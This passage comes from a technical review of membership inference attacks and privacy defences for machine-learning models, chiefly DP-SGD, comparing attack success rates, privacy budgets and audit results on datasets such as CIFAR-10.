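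Even 28.5% probably understates the leak. When they removed the substitution and ran LiRA on the same canaries, the TPR more than doubled, and they suspect that more computationally intensive label-only attacks could close this gap. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* had already warned that hiding a model's confidence cannot stop attacks that use only the predicted class. Chen and Pattabiraman tested such attacks, but measured their success on ordinary records rather than canaries.

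RelaxLoss, by Chen and colleagues, trains a model towards a target loss above zero. Ordinary training pushes the loss on the training data towards zero, well below the loss on new data, and attackers exploit the gap. With RelaxLoss, training proceeds as usual while a batch's average loss is above the target. Once the loss falls below it, the algorithm alternates between steps that raise the loss and steps that spread the probability not assigned to the correct class evenly over the other classes.

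In their tests on CIFAR-10, this lowered the area under the curve for a simple loss-threshold attack from 0.84 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. The defence protected less well against their adaptive attacks. The best attack on one CIFAR-10 network was right 50.0% of the time when the attacker ignored the defence, and 68.2% when the attacker trained shadow models with the defence switched on. On a CIFAR-100 network, the best attack's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 84.2%.

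Aerni and colleagues did not need a special attack for RelaxLoss. LiRA had a TPR of 2.2% on ordinary images and 74.1% on mislabelled canaries, the highest of the five defences. This is probably because RelaxLoss controls only the average loss of a batch, so a single unusual record can still stand out.

### Training on another model's answers: SELENA and data-free distillation

SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, so that each record is missing from ten of them. For each record, it averages the predictions of the ten models that were not trained on it, then trains a final model, the student, to reproduce those averages. Tang and colleagues prove that the group of 25 models leaks nothing about a record to an attacker who makes a single query, on that record.

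The proof does not cover how one record affects the answers for another. Suppose the training data contains a photograph of a cat with the wrong label "truck", and an almost identical photograph with the right label. For the correctly labelled photograph, SELENA consults ten models that did not train on it, but some of them trained on the mislabelled copy and will tend to answer "truck". The student learns this answer, and an attacker can infer from it that the mislabelled photograph was in the data.

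Aerni and colleagues measured this effect in steps. SELENA's TPR was 6.8% on ordinary images and 13.8% on mislabelled ones. When they gave each mislabelled image a correctly labelled duplicate, the TPR rose to 52.7%. It could hardly go much higher, because the duplicate was in the training data only half the time. When they put a copy of every mislabelled image, with its wrong label, in every model's training data, the TPR was 99.7%.

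Aerni and colleagues searched CIFAR-10 and found several natural near-duplicates with different labels, including two very similar birds, one of them labelled "airplane", although Tang and colleagues had conjectured that such records are unlikely in practice. Aerni and colleagues found no pair in which both images had wrong labels, and they concede that the test behind the 99.7% figure is not entirely realistic. For a dataset carefully cleared of duplicates, 13.8% may be a fairer estimate of SELENA's leakage than 52.7%.

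Data-free distillation separates the student from the private data further. A teacher model trains on the private images, and a generator then produces synthetic images that resemble the training data in the teacher's internal statistics. The student learns only from these synthetic images and the teacher's predictions on them. Some earlier papers compared the synthetic images with the real ones by eye and argued on that basis that the method protects privacy.

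This defence had the lowest TPR of the five on ordinary images, at 1.3%, but the second-highest on mislabelled canaries, at 72.2%. The student never saw the canaries or their wrong labels, so the information must have reached it through the synthetic images and the teacher's predictions. Aerni and colleagues did not establish exactly how. They also tried and failed to build a stronger attack than LiRA for this defence, but its true leakage could still be higher.

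### Learning mostly without labels

Aerni and colleagues included self-supervised learning, which was not designed as a privacy defence, to show how a standard test can miss a leak. A network called an encoder first learns from unlabelled images to represent two altered copies of the same image similarly and, in the versions they tested, copies of different images differently. A simple classifier then learns to predict labels from these representations.

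They tested two such methods, SimCLR and MoCo. Standard LiRA had a TPR of 5.8% on SimCLR and 2.0% on MoCo, but it uses the classifier's predictions, while most of the learning happens in the encoder. They therefore measured how similar the encoder's representations of two altered copies of the same image are, since these should be more alike if the image was in the training data. This attack roughly tripled the TPR for SimCLR and raised it to 23.6% for MoCo.

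Since mislabelled canaries don't work here, Aerni and colleagues used 500 images from ImageNet, each from a different class, which look unusual in a CIFAR-10 training set. The TPR on these was 40.6% for SimCLR and 65.0% for MoCo when the attacker had the encoder itself. An attacker who could only query the finished classifier did less well, although the ImageNet images were still much more exposed than ordinary ones.

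### DP-SGD as a heuristic defence

Aerni and colleagues adapted the same network design for DP-SGD. They replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch, with group normalisation, which treats each image separately. They used eight altered copies of every image and a running average of the parameters as the final model. In all runs, they clipped gradients to a length of 1.

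| Setting or result | 88% network | 91% network | Attempt at 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.2 | 0.00625 | 0.003125 |
| Batch size | 2,048 | 64 | 64 |
| Passes over the data | 200 | 16 | 25 |
| ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | about 3,600 | about 1.8 × 10^8 | about 1.1 × 10^9 |
| Accuracy | 88.3% | 91.1% | 91.8% |
| TPR on ordinary images | 0.7% | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| TPR on canaries | 2.7% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

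They chose the settings that reached 88% accuracy with the smallest ε they could find, without using the attacks. An ε of 3,600 gives no useful guarantee, but they could still use ε to rank the settings.

For the 91% network, they reduced both the batch size and the noise multiplier by a factor of 32. This kept the noise in the averaged update the same but made each record a larger share of its batch. With σ = 0.00625, a single clipped gradient can shift the sum by 160 times the standard deviation of the noise, so an attacker who saw every step and knew the other gradients could easily detect it.

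The attacker in these tests saw only the finished model. Aerni and colleagues ran LiRA with mislabelled images, ImageNet images and artificial images as canaries, and reported the highest TPR. The five rivals did much worse:

| Defence | Accuracy | TPR on ordinary images | TPR on canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| Self-supervised learning (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
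| Self-supervised learning (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |

HAMP leaked the least of the rival defences, but its TPR on canaries was more than ten times that of the DP-SGD network with 88% accuracy, and HAMP was also slightly less accurate. The DP-SGD network with 91% accuracy leaked a third as much as HAMP and was three points more accurate. SELENA and data-free distillation came closer to the 91% network's accuracy, but their TPRs were 5.5 and 7.6 times as high as that network's.

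The usual population test would have missed most of this. On ordinary images, HAMP, MoCo and data-free distillation all had slightly lower TPRs than the 91% DP-SGD network.

The DP-SGD figures are good only by comparison. A TPR of 2.7% is 27 times what random guessing achieves at this FPR, and 9.5% is 95 times. Neither would reassure a hospital that needs to protect every patient.

Aerni and colleagues suggest that DP-SGD may be "best-in-class" among practical defences, whether or not a developer needs a provable guarantee. A developer could use the same software in both cases and change only the settings. However, Aerni and colleagues "do not claim" that DP-SGD is the best defence against membership inference "in all settings".

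### How far the comparison carries

The study covers a single dataset of small photographs. Aerni and colleagues reasonably argue that one standard benchmark is enough to reveal flaws in earlier evaluations, but it is not enough to rank defences in general. Chen and colleagues had found that the best existing defence depended on the type of data. DP-SGD did best on images, but label smoothing, which softens the training labels slightly, did best on shopping records. HAMP's lead over DP-SGD was also measured on shopping records. None of these studies tested HAMP on those records with canaries, so the lead may not hold under a stricter test.

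Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) extended the set-up to CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10 in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, and they removed the CIFAR-10 images from it. They attacked undefended networks, RelaxLoss and DP-SGD, again with 64 models and 500 mislabelled canaries. Two of the three authors also wrote the 2024 study, so this is not an independent replication, and their aim was to improve attacks rather than to rank defences.

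Their attack matters for DP-SGD because it needs no shadow models. The attacker estimates a record's normal score by querying the released model on similar images from a test set or an image generator. Across the three datasets and three training methods, the attack worked substantially better than the earlier single-run method of Steinke and colleagues, and came much closer to the performance of attacks that use shadow models. An attacker without the resources to train shadow models is therefore a more serious threat than earlier tests suggested.

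Some choices in the 2024 study may have favoured DP-SGD. The study trained HAMP and RelaxLoss without flipped or shifted copies of the images, as in their original papers, but used eight copies of each image for DP-SGD. The LiRA researchers had found that training on altered copies makes a model harder to attack, so some of the gap may come from the copies rather than from clipping and noise. The study also kept SELENA's published settings, which left it almost five points above the required accuracy, and did not try to trade that surplus for more privacy.

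The canaries also differed, since the SELENA test used duplicates and the DP-SGD test did not. Without duplicates, SELENA's TPR was 13.8%, compared with 9.5% for the DP-SGD network with 91% accuracy, and SELENA was nearly two points more accurate. On that evidence the two are fairly close, and the case against SELENA depends largely on how often mislabelled near-duplicates occur.

The attackers also had different access, since the self-supervised figures come from an attacker who holds the encoder and the DP-SGD figures from one who can only query the final model. Aerni and colleagues knew of no attack on a finished DP-SGD model that beat LiRA, but a stronger attacker can learn much more. Modi and colleagues note that audits have certified leakage within about 30% of DP-SGD's proven budget under several threat models, including some where the attacker sees only the final model. They add that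 almost all of these audits targeted DP-SGD, so the rival defences have had far less scrutiny.

### Why accuracy near 92% may require memorisation

DP-SGD itself failed to protect the canaries when Aerni and colleagues pushed its accuracy towards 92%. Halving the noise and training for nine more passes over the data raised accuracy by only 0.7 points, but it raised the TPR on canaries from 9.5% to 63.2%. SELENA was more accurate than this network and leaked less, although both had a TPR above 50%, which makes them unsuitable for sensitive data.

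One possible explanation is that a model may have to memorise some records to be as accurate as possible, as Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). By his definition, a learning algorithm memorises a record's label if the model predicts that label after training on the record, but would be unlikely to predict it without the record. Membership inference attacks rely on much the same difference.

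Many datasets have a long tail, with a few common kinds of example and a great many rare ones. Suppose only one of 50,000 training images shows a boat on land. Unless the model memorises that image's label, it will probably misclassify the next boat on land.

One rare kind of image hardly affects accuracy, but many of them together do. If 1,000 kinds each make up one in 50,000 images, together they account for 2% of all images. A model that doesn't memorise its single training example of each could lose up to two points of accuracy, about the size of the gaps between the best defences in this comparison.

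Mislabelled records become exposed for the same reason. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, explains that a learning algorithm cannot distinguish a rare but useful example from a mislabelled one, since neither resembles anything else in the data. A model that memorises photos of boats on land will therefore tend to memorise a cat labelled "truck" as well. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

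Feldman's theorem concerns idealised data and does not establish how accurate a CIFAR-10 model can be before it has to memorise. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how well such results carry over to typical datasets. The sharp rise in DP-SGD's leakage near 92% accuracy fits the theory, but it could also reflect a weakness of DP-SGD at very low noise. SELENA's 13.8% on mislabelled images without duplicates, at almost 93% accuracy, suggests that a model can be this accurate without memorising most isolated labelling errors.

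Aerni and colleagues think that very high accuracy and strong privacy are probably incompatible in practice for models trained without public data, but they leave a formal statement as an open question. Pretraining on public images may supply some of the rare examples, which would reduce the need to memorise private ones.

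## Why can DP-SGD protect when its guarantee says almost nothing?

The most private DP-SGD network that Aerni and colleagues trained had a privacy budget of about 3,600, which allows an almost perfect attack. Their best attack still found only 2.7% of the canaries at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The two results are compatible because the guarantee only sets an upper limit on an attack's success, but it doesn't explain why this attack found so few canaries.

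Four things may explain this protection. ε is a crude summary of the effect of Gaussian noise. The standard analysis also assumes that the attacker sees every training step and knows every other record, and that the target record changes the model as much as clipping allows every time it enters a batch. At budgets in the thousands, the attacker's lack of access to the training steps and the smaller effect of real records seem to matter most, but no existing theory predicts a figure like 2.7%.

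### One (ε, δ) pair understates Gaussian noise

The generic limits on the TPR hold for every algorithm that satisfies a given (ε, δ) pair, including very badly behaved ones. DP-SGD is a particular algorithm whose noise has a known shape. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) introduced a measure that uses this shape. A training method has Gaussian privacy μ if detecting a record is at least as hard as the following task: given a single number, decide whether it came from a bell curve centred on 0 or from one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker's TPR then satisfies

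TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ),

where Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, convert ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ to μ = 1.67. An attacker who accepts an FPR of 0.1% must place the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above 0. The curve for members is centred on 1.67, which is 1.42 standard deviations below the threshold, so only about 7.7% of members exceed it. The generic limit for the same ε and δ is 99.97%.

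The two limits differ so much because the same noise satisfies many (ε, δ) pairs. Noise that gives ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ also gives ε = 4 at a δ of about 0.025. Putting this second pair into the generic formula caps the TPR at 55 × 0.1% + 2.5%, or about 8%. The first pair alone doesn't imply this cap, because another algorithm could satisfy it and still have a much larger δ at ε = 4.

The Gaussian description fits real training runs well. Gomez and colleagues found that μ = 1.57 almost perfectly matched the exact privacy limits of the CIFAR-10 network that De and colleagues had trained to 81.4% accuracy at ε = 8. At a false-positive rate of 10%, this μ limits an attack's true-positive rate to 61%, while the (ε, δ) pair alone would allow 99.95%. Gomez and colleagues therefore want researchers to report μ instead of ε.

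The advantage disappears as the budget grows. The table uses δ = 10⁻⁵ throughout, and its larger values of μ come from the conversion formula in Kulynych and Honkela (2026), *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*.

| Budget ε | Gaussian μ | Generic cap on TPR at 0.1% FPR | Gaussian cap on TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
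| 8 | 1.67 | 99.97% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 2.0 | practically 100% | 13.8% |
| 20 | 3.4 | practically 100% | 64% |
| 43 | 6.0 | practically 100% | 99.8% |
| 3,600 | 81 | practically 100% | practically 100% |

So the shape of the noise explains why a network with a budget of 8 can resist attacks well, but not why one with a budget above about 40 would. The Gaussian description may also be inaccurate at these larger budgets. Gomez and colleagues consider it accurate when the noise multiplier is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps, but Aerni and colleagues used noise multipliers of 0.2 and below.

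### Most attackers see only the finished model

Privacy accountants add up the privacy loss from every training step as if the attacker could inspect the model after each one, but most real attackers get only the final model or its answers to queries.

*Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2022) proves that, for some simple models, the privacy loss stops growing after a short initial period if the attacker sees only the final model. Under the standard analysis, the privacy loss grows with every step. The proof requires a smooth convex training loss, where the error forms a single bowl. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the theorem does not cover them.

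Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, offer an estimate instead of a proof. They pretend that the loss is linear in the model's parameters, so that a record's gradient is the same at every step, whatever else happens in training. The final model is then just the starting point plus a sum of gradients and noise. In units of the clipping threshold, and along the direction of the target's gradient, the attacker has to tell apart two distributions:

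- without the record: N(0, σ²T)
- with the record: Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T)

Here T is the number of steps, q is the sampling rate and σ is the noise multiplier. The binomial term counts how many batches included the record, and the normal term is the noise from all T steps. Software can compute the ε for this pair.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate. The record joins about qT batches, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of σ√T, so the two distributions are about

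q√T / σ

standard deviations apart. For the network with 81.4% accuracy (batches of 16,384, 2,000 steps and σ = 9.4), this gives 1.56, almost the same as the μ of 1.57 from the full analysis. Hiding the steps therefore gains almost nothing when batches are large and noise is heavy. It gains much more with small batches and little noise. An attacker who sees every step can then pick out the few steps that used the record, whereas the final model mixes them with the noise of all the others.

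The linear assumption is unrealistic for learning, since a linear loss has no minimum. Steinke and colleagues defend it by arguing that known audits succeed most when the canary's gradient stays constant and does not depend on the other records, as is the case with a linear loss.

They tested the heuristic on CIFAR-10 by training 512 networks with a canary and 512 without it for each experiment:

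| Batch size | Accuracy | Standard ε | Heuristic ε | Empirical ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 79.5% | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| 512 | 79.9% | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| 256 | 78.2% | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |

Smaller batches raised the standard ε from 8 to 14 but hardly changed the accuracy, the heuristic or the audit. When the language model Gemma 2 was adapted to a set of conversations, smaller batches again raised the standard ε, from 8 to 26, while the heuristic stayed at about 6 and the audit at about 2. At least part of a large budget can therefore come from the analysis rather than from extra leakage.

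Steinke and colleagues' figures don't fully support their claim that the heuristic is predictive of audits. In realistic training, the audited values never exceeded the heuristic values, but they were about a quarter as large. The two came close only in an artificial test, where all the other records had gradients of zero and the researchers could simulate 100,000 runs with the canary and 100,000 without it.

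The heuristic can also be too low, as three constructed cases show. The first adds a regulariser, a penalty that shrinks the parameters at each step. With three steps, q = 0.1 and σ = 1, the true ε was 2.274 and the heuristic gave 2.222. Across many such settings, the true ε exceeded the heuristic by at most about 3%. The second uses a contrived penalty that shifts each parameter's value to the next position after every step and magnifies it, so the final model contains a noisy copy of its whole training history. An attacker with the final model then learns as much as one who saw every step. The third has the same effect without a penalty, because the model and all the training records except the target are chosen maliciously. These cases are unlikely in practice, but they show that the heuristic is not a guarantee.

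### Applying the heuristic to the high-utility networks

Aerni and colleagues published enough settings to calculate the separation q√T/σ for their three DP-SGD networks. The last row inverts the Gaussian formula to give the separation at which a perfect attacker would reach the TPR they measured.

| | 88% network | 91% network | Attempt at 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ε | about 3,600 | about 1.8 × 10^8 | about 1.1 × 10^9 |
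| Separation in the linear model | 14 | 23 | 57 |
| TPR that this separation allows | practically 100% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| Measured TPR on canaries | 2.7% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| Separation implied by the measured TPR | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

Much of the size of these budgets comes from the standard analysis's assumption that the attacker sees every training step. With the steps hidden, the 91% network has a separation of 23, which the Gaussian formula converts to an ε of about 360. The heuristic ε is higher than that because the number of batches a record joins is random, but it is still far below the standard analysis's 180 million. From the most private network to the least private, the standard ε grows about 300,000-fold, while the separation grows fourfold and the separation implied by the attacks grows threefold. At these budgets, the separation q√T/σ looks like a much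 better guide to leakage than the standard ε, although three networks are too few to establish a rule.

It does not explain the protection itself, because under the linear model an attacker could detect nearly every canary in all three networks even with every intermediate step hidden. The measured separations are 12 to 17 times smaller than the linear model allows, so something else must weaken either the record's influence or the attack.

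### Real attackers know less about the data

Differential privacy assumes that the attacker knows every training record except the target. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?*, replace this attacker with a less informed one. Their attacker knows a parent set X of 2n records, for example all the patients of a hospital, and knows that the training set D is a random half of it. A training method A satisfies ε-practical membership privacy for X if, for every record x in X and every set S of possible outcomes,

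e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[A(D) ∈ S | x ∈ D] / Pr[A(D) ∈ S | x ∉ D] ≤ e^ε.

Unlike in ordinary differential privacy, the probabilities cover the random choice of D as well as the method's randomness, so the attacker's uncertainty about the other records acts as extra noise. If the condition holds, the attacker guesses membership correctly with probability at most 1/(1 + e^(−ε)).

The main example is the exponential mechanism, which picks an option from a list at random, favouring better ones. For certain parent sets, a mechanism with an ordinary ε of 7.5 has a practical ε of only 0.1. This lowers the limit on the attacker's success from 99.9% to 52.5%.

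Other cases are less reassuring. With six training records drawn from a bell curve, an ordinary ε of about 28.5 became a practical ε of 2.14. Lowy and colleagues call this a meaningful guarantee, but it still lets an attacker be right 89% of the time. Most of the reduction came from restricting the ordinary definition to datasets drawn from that parent set, which alone lowered ε to 5. The attacker's uncertainty accounted for the rest. When Lowy and colleagues added extreme outliers, that uncertainty accounted for most of the reduction, from an ordinary ε of 10 to a practical ε of 0.123.

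These results do not carry over easily to DP-SGD. The exact calculation becomes too slow beyond a handful of records, and the simulations with Gaussian noise used 100 records and estimated an average, which is far simpler than training a network. They also set δ to 0.01, which is too large for 100 records. Lowy and colleagues warn that an attacker may learn more about the data from later releases, which could weaken the protection that comes from the attacker's uncertainty. They do not recommend their definition as a substitute for differential privacy.

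The attacker's ignorance of the training data also cannot explain the 2.7%, because the victim and shadow models in that test shared every training image except the canaries. The attacker therefore knew roughly 99% of the data and was uncertain only about the other canaries.

Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference*, narrow the attacker's goal instead. They derive limits for particular attacks directly from the training settings, without calculating ε first. For membership inference, the limit is approximately

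TPR − FPR ≤ erf(q√T / (√2 σ)),

where erf is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. It contains the same ratio as the linear heuristic. To hold an attacker's accuracy to 51% over 5,000 steps, for example, a developer needs a sampling rate of no more than about 0.00035 times the noise multiplier.

They also derive a limit on attribute inference, where the attacker knows most of a person's record and tries to deduce one sensitive entry, such as age. This limit depends on how much the gradient changes when that entry changes, which the software measures during training. On a set of shopping records, their best network allowed an attacker to guess membership with 57% accuracy, but whether a customer had bought a certain product with only 51% accuracy, where chance is 50%. A developer who worries only about attributes could therefore use less noise than the membership limit requires.

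The membership limit is uninformative at high utility. A separation of 14 makes erf practically 1, and Cherubin and colleagues advise against using the formula when the noise multiplier is below 1. They also assume an attacker who sees every update. They report that they tried and failed to derive a tighter limit for an attacker who sees only the final model, because a record that has entered a batch may influence every later gradient of every other record, and accounting for all those influences gave a trivial result.

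### Clipping works without noise

Clipping may protect records even without noise. Late in ordinary training, the model fits most records well, so their gradients are small, but a mislabelled image can still produce a gradient large enough to dominate its batch. Clipping prevents this by limiting each record's contribution to the average gradient, which at a batch size of 2,048 is at most 1/2,048 of the clipping threshold. Clipping alone gives no formal guarantee, because an attacker who knows all the other gradients can subtract them and recover the remaining record's clipped gradient.

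The small networks that Carlini and colleagues trained with clipping alone resisted LiRA better, but their accuracy depended heavily on the threshold, at 84.0% with gradients clipped to a length of 10 and 61.3% with a length of 1. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) also found that clipping to 10 significantly reduced both the success of newer attacks and the accuracy of a larger network. With a noise multiplier of 0.2, LiRA identified 0.13% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, which is close to chance. In the shopping-records test by Chen and Pattabiraman, clipping alone protected members much better than non-members, reducing the attack's ability to identify non-members by only 36%.

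These tests attacked ordinary records, which are hard to detect even without clipping. Most of the clipped networks were also less accurate, so they may have leaked less simply because they had learned less.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) separated clipping from noise more carefully in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned four small language models on text containing planted email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. They then prompted each model with the text before a planted value and checked whether it produced that value. The training settings differed only in clipping and noise.

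| Model | Repetitions | Recovered, ordinary training | Recovered, clipping only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 46.9% | 5.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 88.1% | 40.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 61.7% | 83.3% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 50 | 45.8% | about 45% |

With clipping, a fourth model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, leaked almost none of the planted values at 10 repetitions, compared with 64.4% without clipping, but it leaked all of them at 50. Clipping therefore delayed the leak in two models, barely affected it in VaultGemma-1B, and coincided with a larger one in Gemma-3-1B. The delay makes sense because clipping limits the effect of each copy of a secret separately, and those effects add up.

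With noise added at ε = 5, Noor and colleagues recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts. That budget covers a single training example, so for a phone number that appears in 50 examples the guarantee is practically meaningless. The noise also reduced accuracy. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, LLaMA's accuracy fell from 80.7% with clipping alone to 47.4%, while random guessing among the three answers would give about 33%. Part of the protection may again come from the model having learned little.

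### Audits that come close to the limit

Real attacks fall far below the proven budget, but the proof is not too pessimistic, at least for budgets of about 10 or less. Audits come close to the proven budget when they make the attacker artificially strong by giving it enough of the powers that the analysis assumes.

Steinke and colleagues describe an audit of this kind that Nasr and colleagues set up in 2021, in which the attacker inserts a chosen gradient directly into training and sees every update. The audit was tightest when all the other records had gradients close to zero. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), by Nasr and mostly different co-authors, obtained nearly tight results with natural training data, but the attacker still had to see every update.

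In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) hid the training steps from the attacker but let the attacker choose the network's initial parameters. DP-SGD's proof holds for any starting point, so the attacker can pick the one that makes a canary easiest to detect.

| Audit | What the attacker sees | What the attacker chooses | Result |
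|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, 2021 | Every update | The canary's gradient and, in the tightest version, the other records | Close to the proven ε |
| *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* | Every update | The canary's gradient | Close to the proven ε |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 1,000 records | Outputs of the final model | The initial parameters | 7.21 (MNIST) and 6.95 (CIFAR-10) at a proven ε of 10 |
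| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, full data | Outputs of the final model | The initial parameters | 6.48 (MNIST) and 4.96 (CIFAR-10) at a proven ε of 10 |
| Steinke and colleagues, malicious dataset | The final model | The model and all the records | Matches the proven ε |

The malicious dataset matters most for theory. It shows that hiding the training steps does not always help, so any proof of better protection for the final model must assume something about the data or the network. The audit by Annamalai and De Cristofaro is more worrying in practice, because its attacker chooses the starting parameters but sees only the final model's outputs. Developers often start from parameters that someone else has published, and the publisher could have chosen them as this attacker does.

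Attacks become much weaker when the attacker cannot see the training steps or control the setting. Steinke and colleagues inserted chosen gradients into training on natural images, which had been the strongest attack when the attacker could see every step. When they looked only at the final model, this attack did worse than adding a malicious image to the training data. They also list an audit of the final model by Cebere, Bellet and Papernot among several whose estimates fall far below the proven budget.

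### What remains unexplained

No theory yet explains the gap of 12 to 17 times between the linear model and the attacks on the high-utility networks, but several causes are plausible. The canary's gradient may shrink below the clipping threshold once the network has learned the wrong label. The gradient's direction may also change from step to step, so that its contributions partly cancel. Later steps may overwrite what the network learned from the canary. The random choice of the other records in each batch also adds variation that the linear model ignores. The audits by Steinke and colleagues suggest that this last cause matters, since their results approached the heuristic only after they set the other gradients to zero.

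The attack may also be weak. LiRA uses only the model's confidence on the target image, while the attacker in the linear model examines the parameters in the best possible direction. Carlini and colleagues tried one simple use of the parameters, the size of the gradient on the target record, and found no improvement at low FPRs, but they did not test more elaborate ones.

These causes have different consequences for a developer. If the canary has little influence on the final model, the protection should hold against better attacks. If LiRA misses most of the evidence, a stronger attack could raise the 2.7% considerably even if the network stayed the same. An experiment could distinguish these causes by training the 88% network many times, giving the attacker the final parameters, and then removing the noise, the clipping and the variation from other records one at a time.

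## Does the protection survive stronger attacks, independent tests and coding errors?

DP-SGD's protection has mostly held up so far. Newer attacks on DP-SGD models have been only slightly more successful than LiRA, and combining the outputs of several models has helped attackers a little. In a red-team exercise on plant genetics, however, one attack still worked at ε = 200, and the models barely learned anything at ε = 10. Researchers have also shown that some published budgets understate the true ε, which is a serious problem for a developer who relies on ε = 8 but hardly matters to one who has already accepted ε = 3,600.

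### Newer attacks at different noise levels

The evidence that DP-SGD protects well at high accuracy comes mainly from tests using the LiRA attack, so a better attack could weaken that evidence. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (Brännvall, 2026) compared LiRA with two newer attacks, RMIA and BaVarIA, on models trained with DP-SGD.

All three attacks use shadow models, but they differ in what they estimate for each record. LiRA estimates four numbers per record, a mean and a variance for each of its two curves. RMIA needs only one typical score per record, pooled over all the shadow models. BaVarIA keeps LiRA's approach but pulls each record's variance towards the average for all records, which helps when the attacker has few shadow models.

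Brännvall retrained the victim and shadow models on four datasets (two of images, one of location records and one of shopping records), with gradients clipped to a length of 10. Each attack used 64 shadow models. The results are TPRs at an FPR of 1%, averaged over 32 victims, and blind guessing would give a TPR of 1%.

| Data | Noise multiplier σ | ε | Accuracy | TPR, LiRA | TPR, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
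| CIFAR-10 | none | none | 76.1% | 15.0% | 15.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | over 1 million | 71.6% | 4.5% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | over 10,000 | 71.2% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 54.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Location records | none | none | 66.4% | 13.9% | 15.3% |
| Location records | 0.01 | over 100,000 | 64.6% | 8.1% | 8.4% |
| Location records | 0.1 | over 1,000 | 55.8% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| Location records | 1.0 | 8.9 | 7.1% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

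Across the four datasets and three noise levels, the best attack never beat LiRA by more than 0.6 percentage points. That is up to a third more in relative terms, but it doesn't change the overall conclusion. On CIFAR-10, a tiny amount of noise, with a privacy budget above a million, cut the best attack's TPR by more than two thirds and lowered accuracy by 4.5 points.

The best attack depends on the amount of noise. By area under the curve (AUC), RMIA led on one of the four datasets without noise, and on two, three and then all four as the noise increased. Noise leaves little signal about any single record, so LiRA's four estimates become unreliable and RMIA's cruder pooled estimate works better. An evaluator who runs only LiRA will therefore slightly understate the leakage of a noisy model.

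Even without noise, the CIFAR-10 network was only 76.1% accurate, so these are not high-utility models. The attacks also targeted ordinary records rather than canaries. The low leakage at σ = 1.0 partly reflects failed training, since the location model was only 7.1% accurate and had learned little that could leak.

Rita and colleagues' attack calibrates its scores with similar images instead of shadow models. It is a stricter test in both respects because it targets mislabelled canaries in high-utility models. The table gives its true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, followed by LiRA's.

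| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.0% / 97.0% | 99.0% / 99.7% | 79.1% / 91.3% |
| RelaxLoss | 21.5% / 69.2% | 84.6% / 98.3% | 53.7% / 78.5% |
| DP-SGD | 2.5% / 12.2% | 4.4% / 13.9% | 1.8% / 4.4% |

LiRA did better than the new attack in all nine cases, so the new attack reveals no leakage that LiRA had missed. This was a weaker version of LiRA that uses only shadow models trained without the target record, so the full version might find somewhat more leakage.

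DP-SGD also protected better than the alternatives against the attack that needs less compute. That attack achieved at least 85% of LiRA's TPR without a defence, but only 20% to 40% against DP-SGD. DP-SGD outperformed RelaxLoss on all three datasets and against both attacks. Under LiRA, RelaxLoss leaked 6 to 18 times as much as DP-SGD.

The attack's figures probably overstate its success a little. Its strongest version scores the similar images on a copy of the model saved early in training, which an auditor has but an outsider usually doesn't. Rita and colleagues also tried many settings for the image generator and reported the best result.

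### The NIST genomics exercise

In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a red-team exercise in which outside teams attacked models that NIST had trained on genetic data. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (De Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes the membership inference part, in which De Carvalho Bertoli's attack had the highest overall score. The paper is therefore a successful attacker's account, although the event's platform scored the main test.

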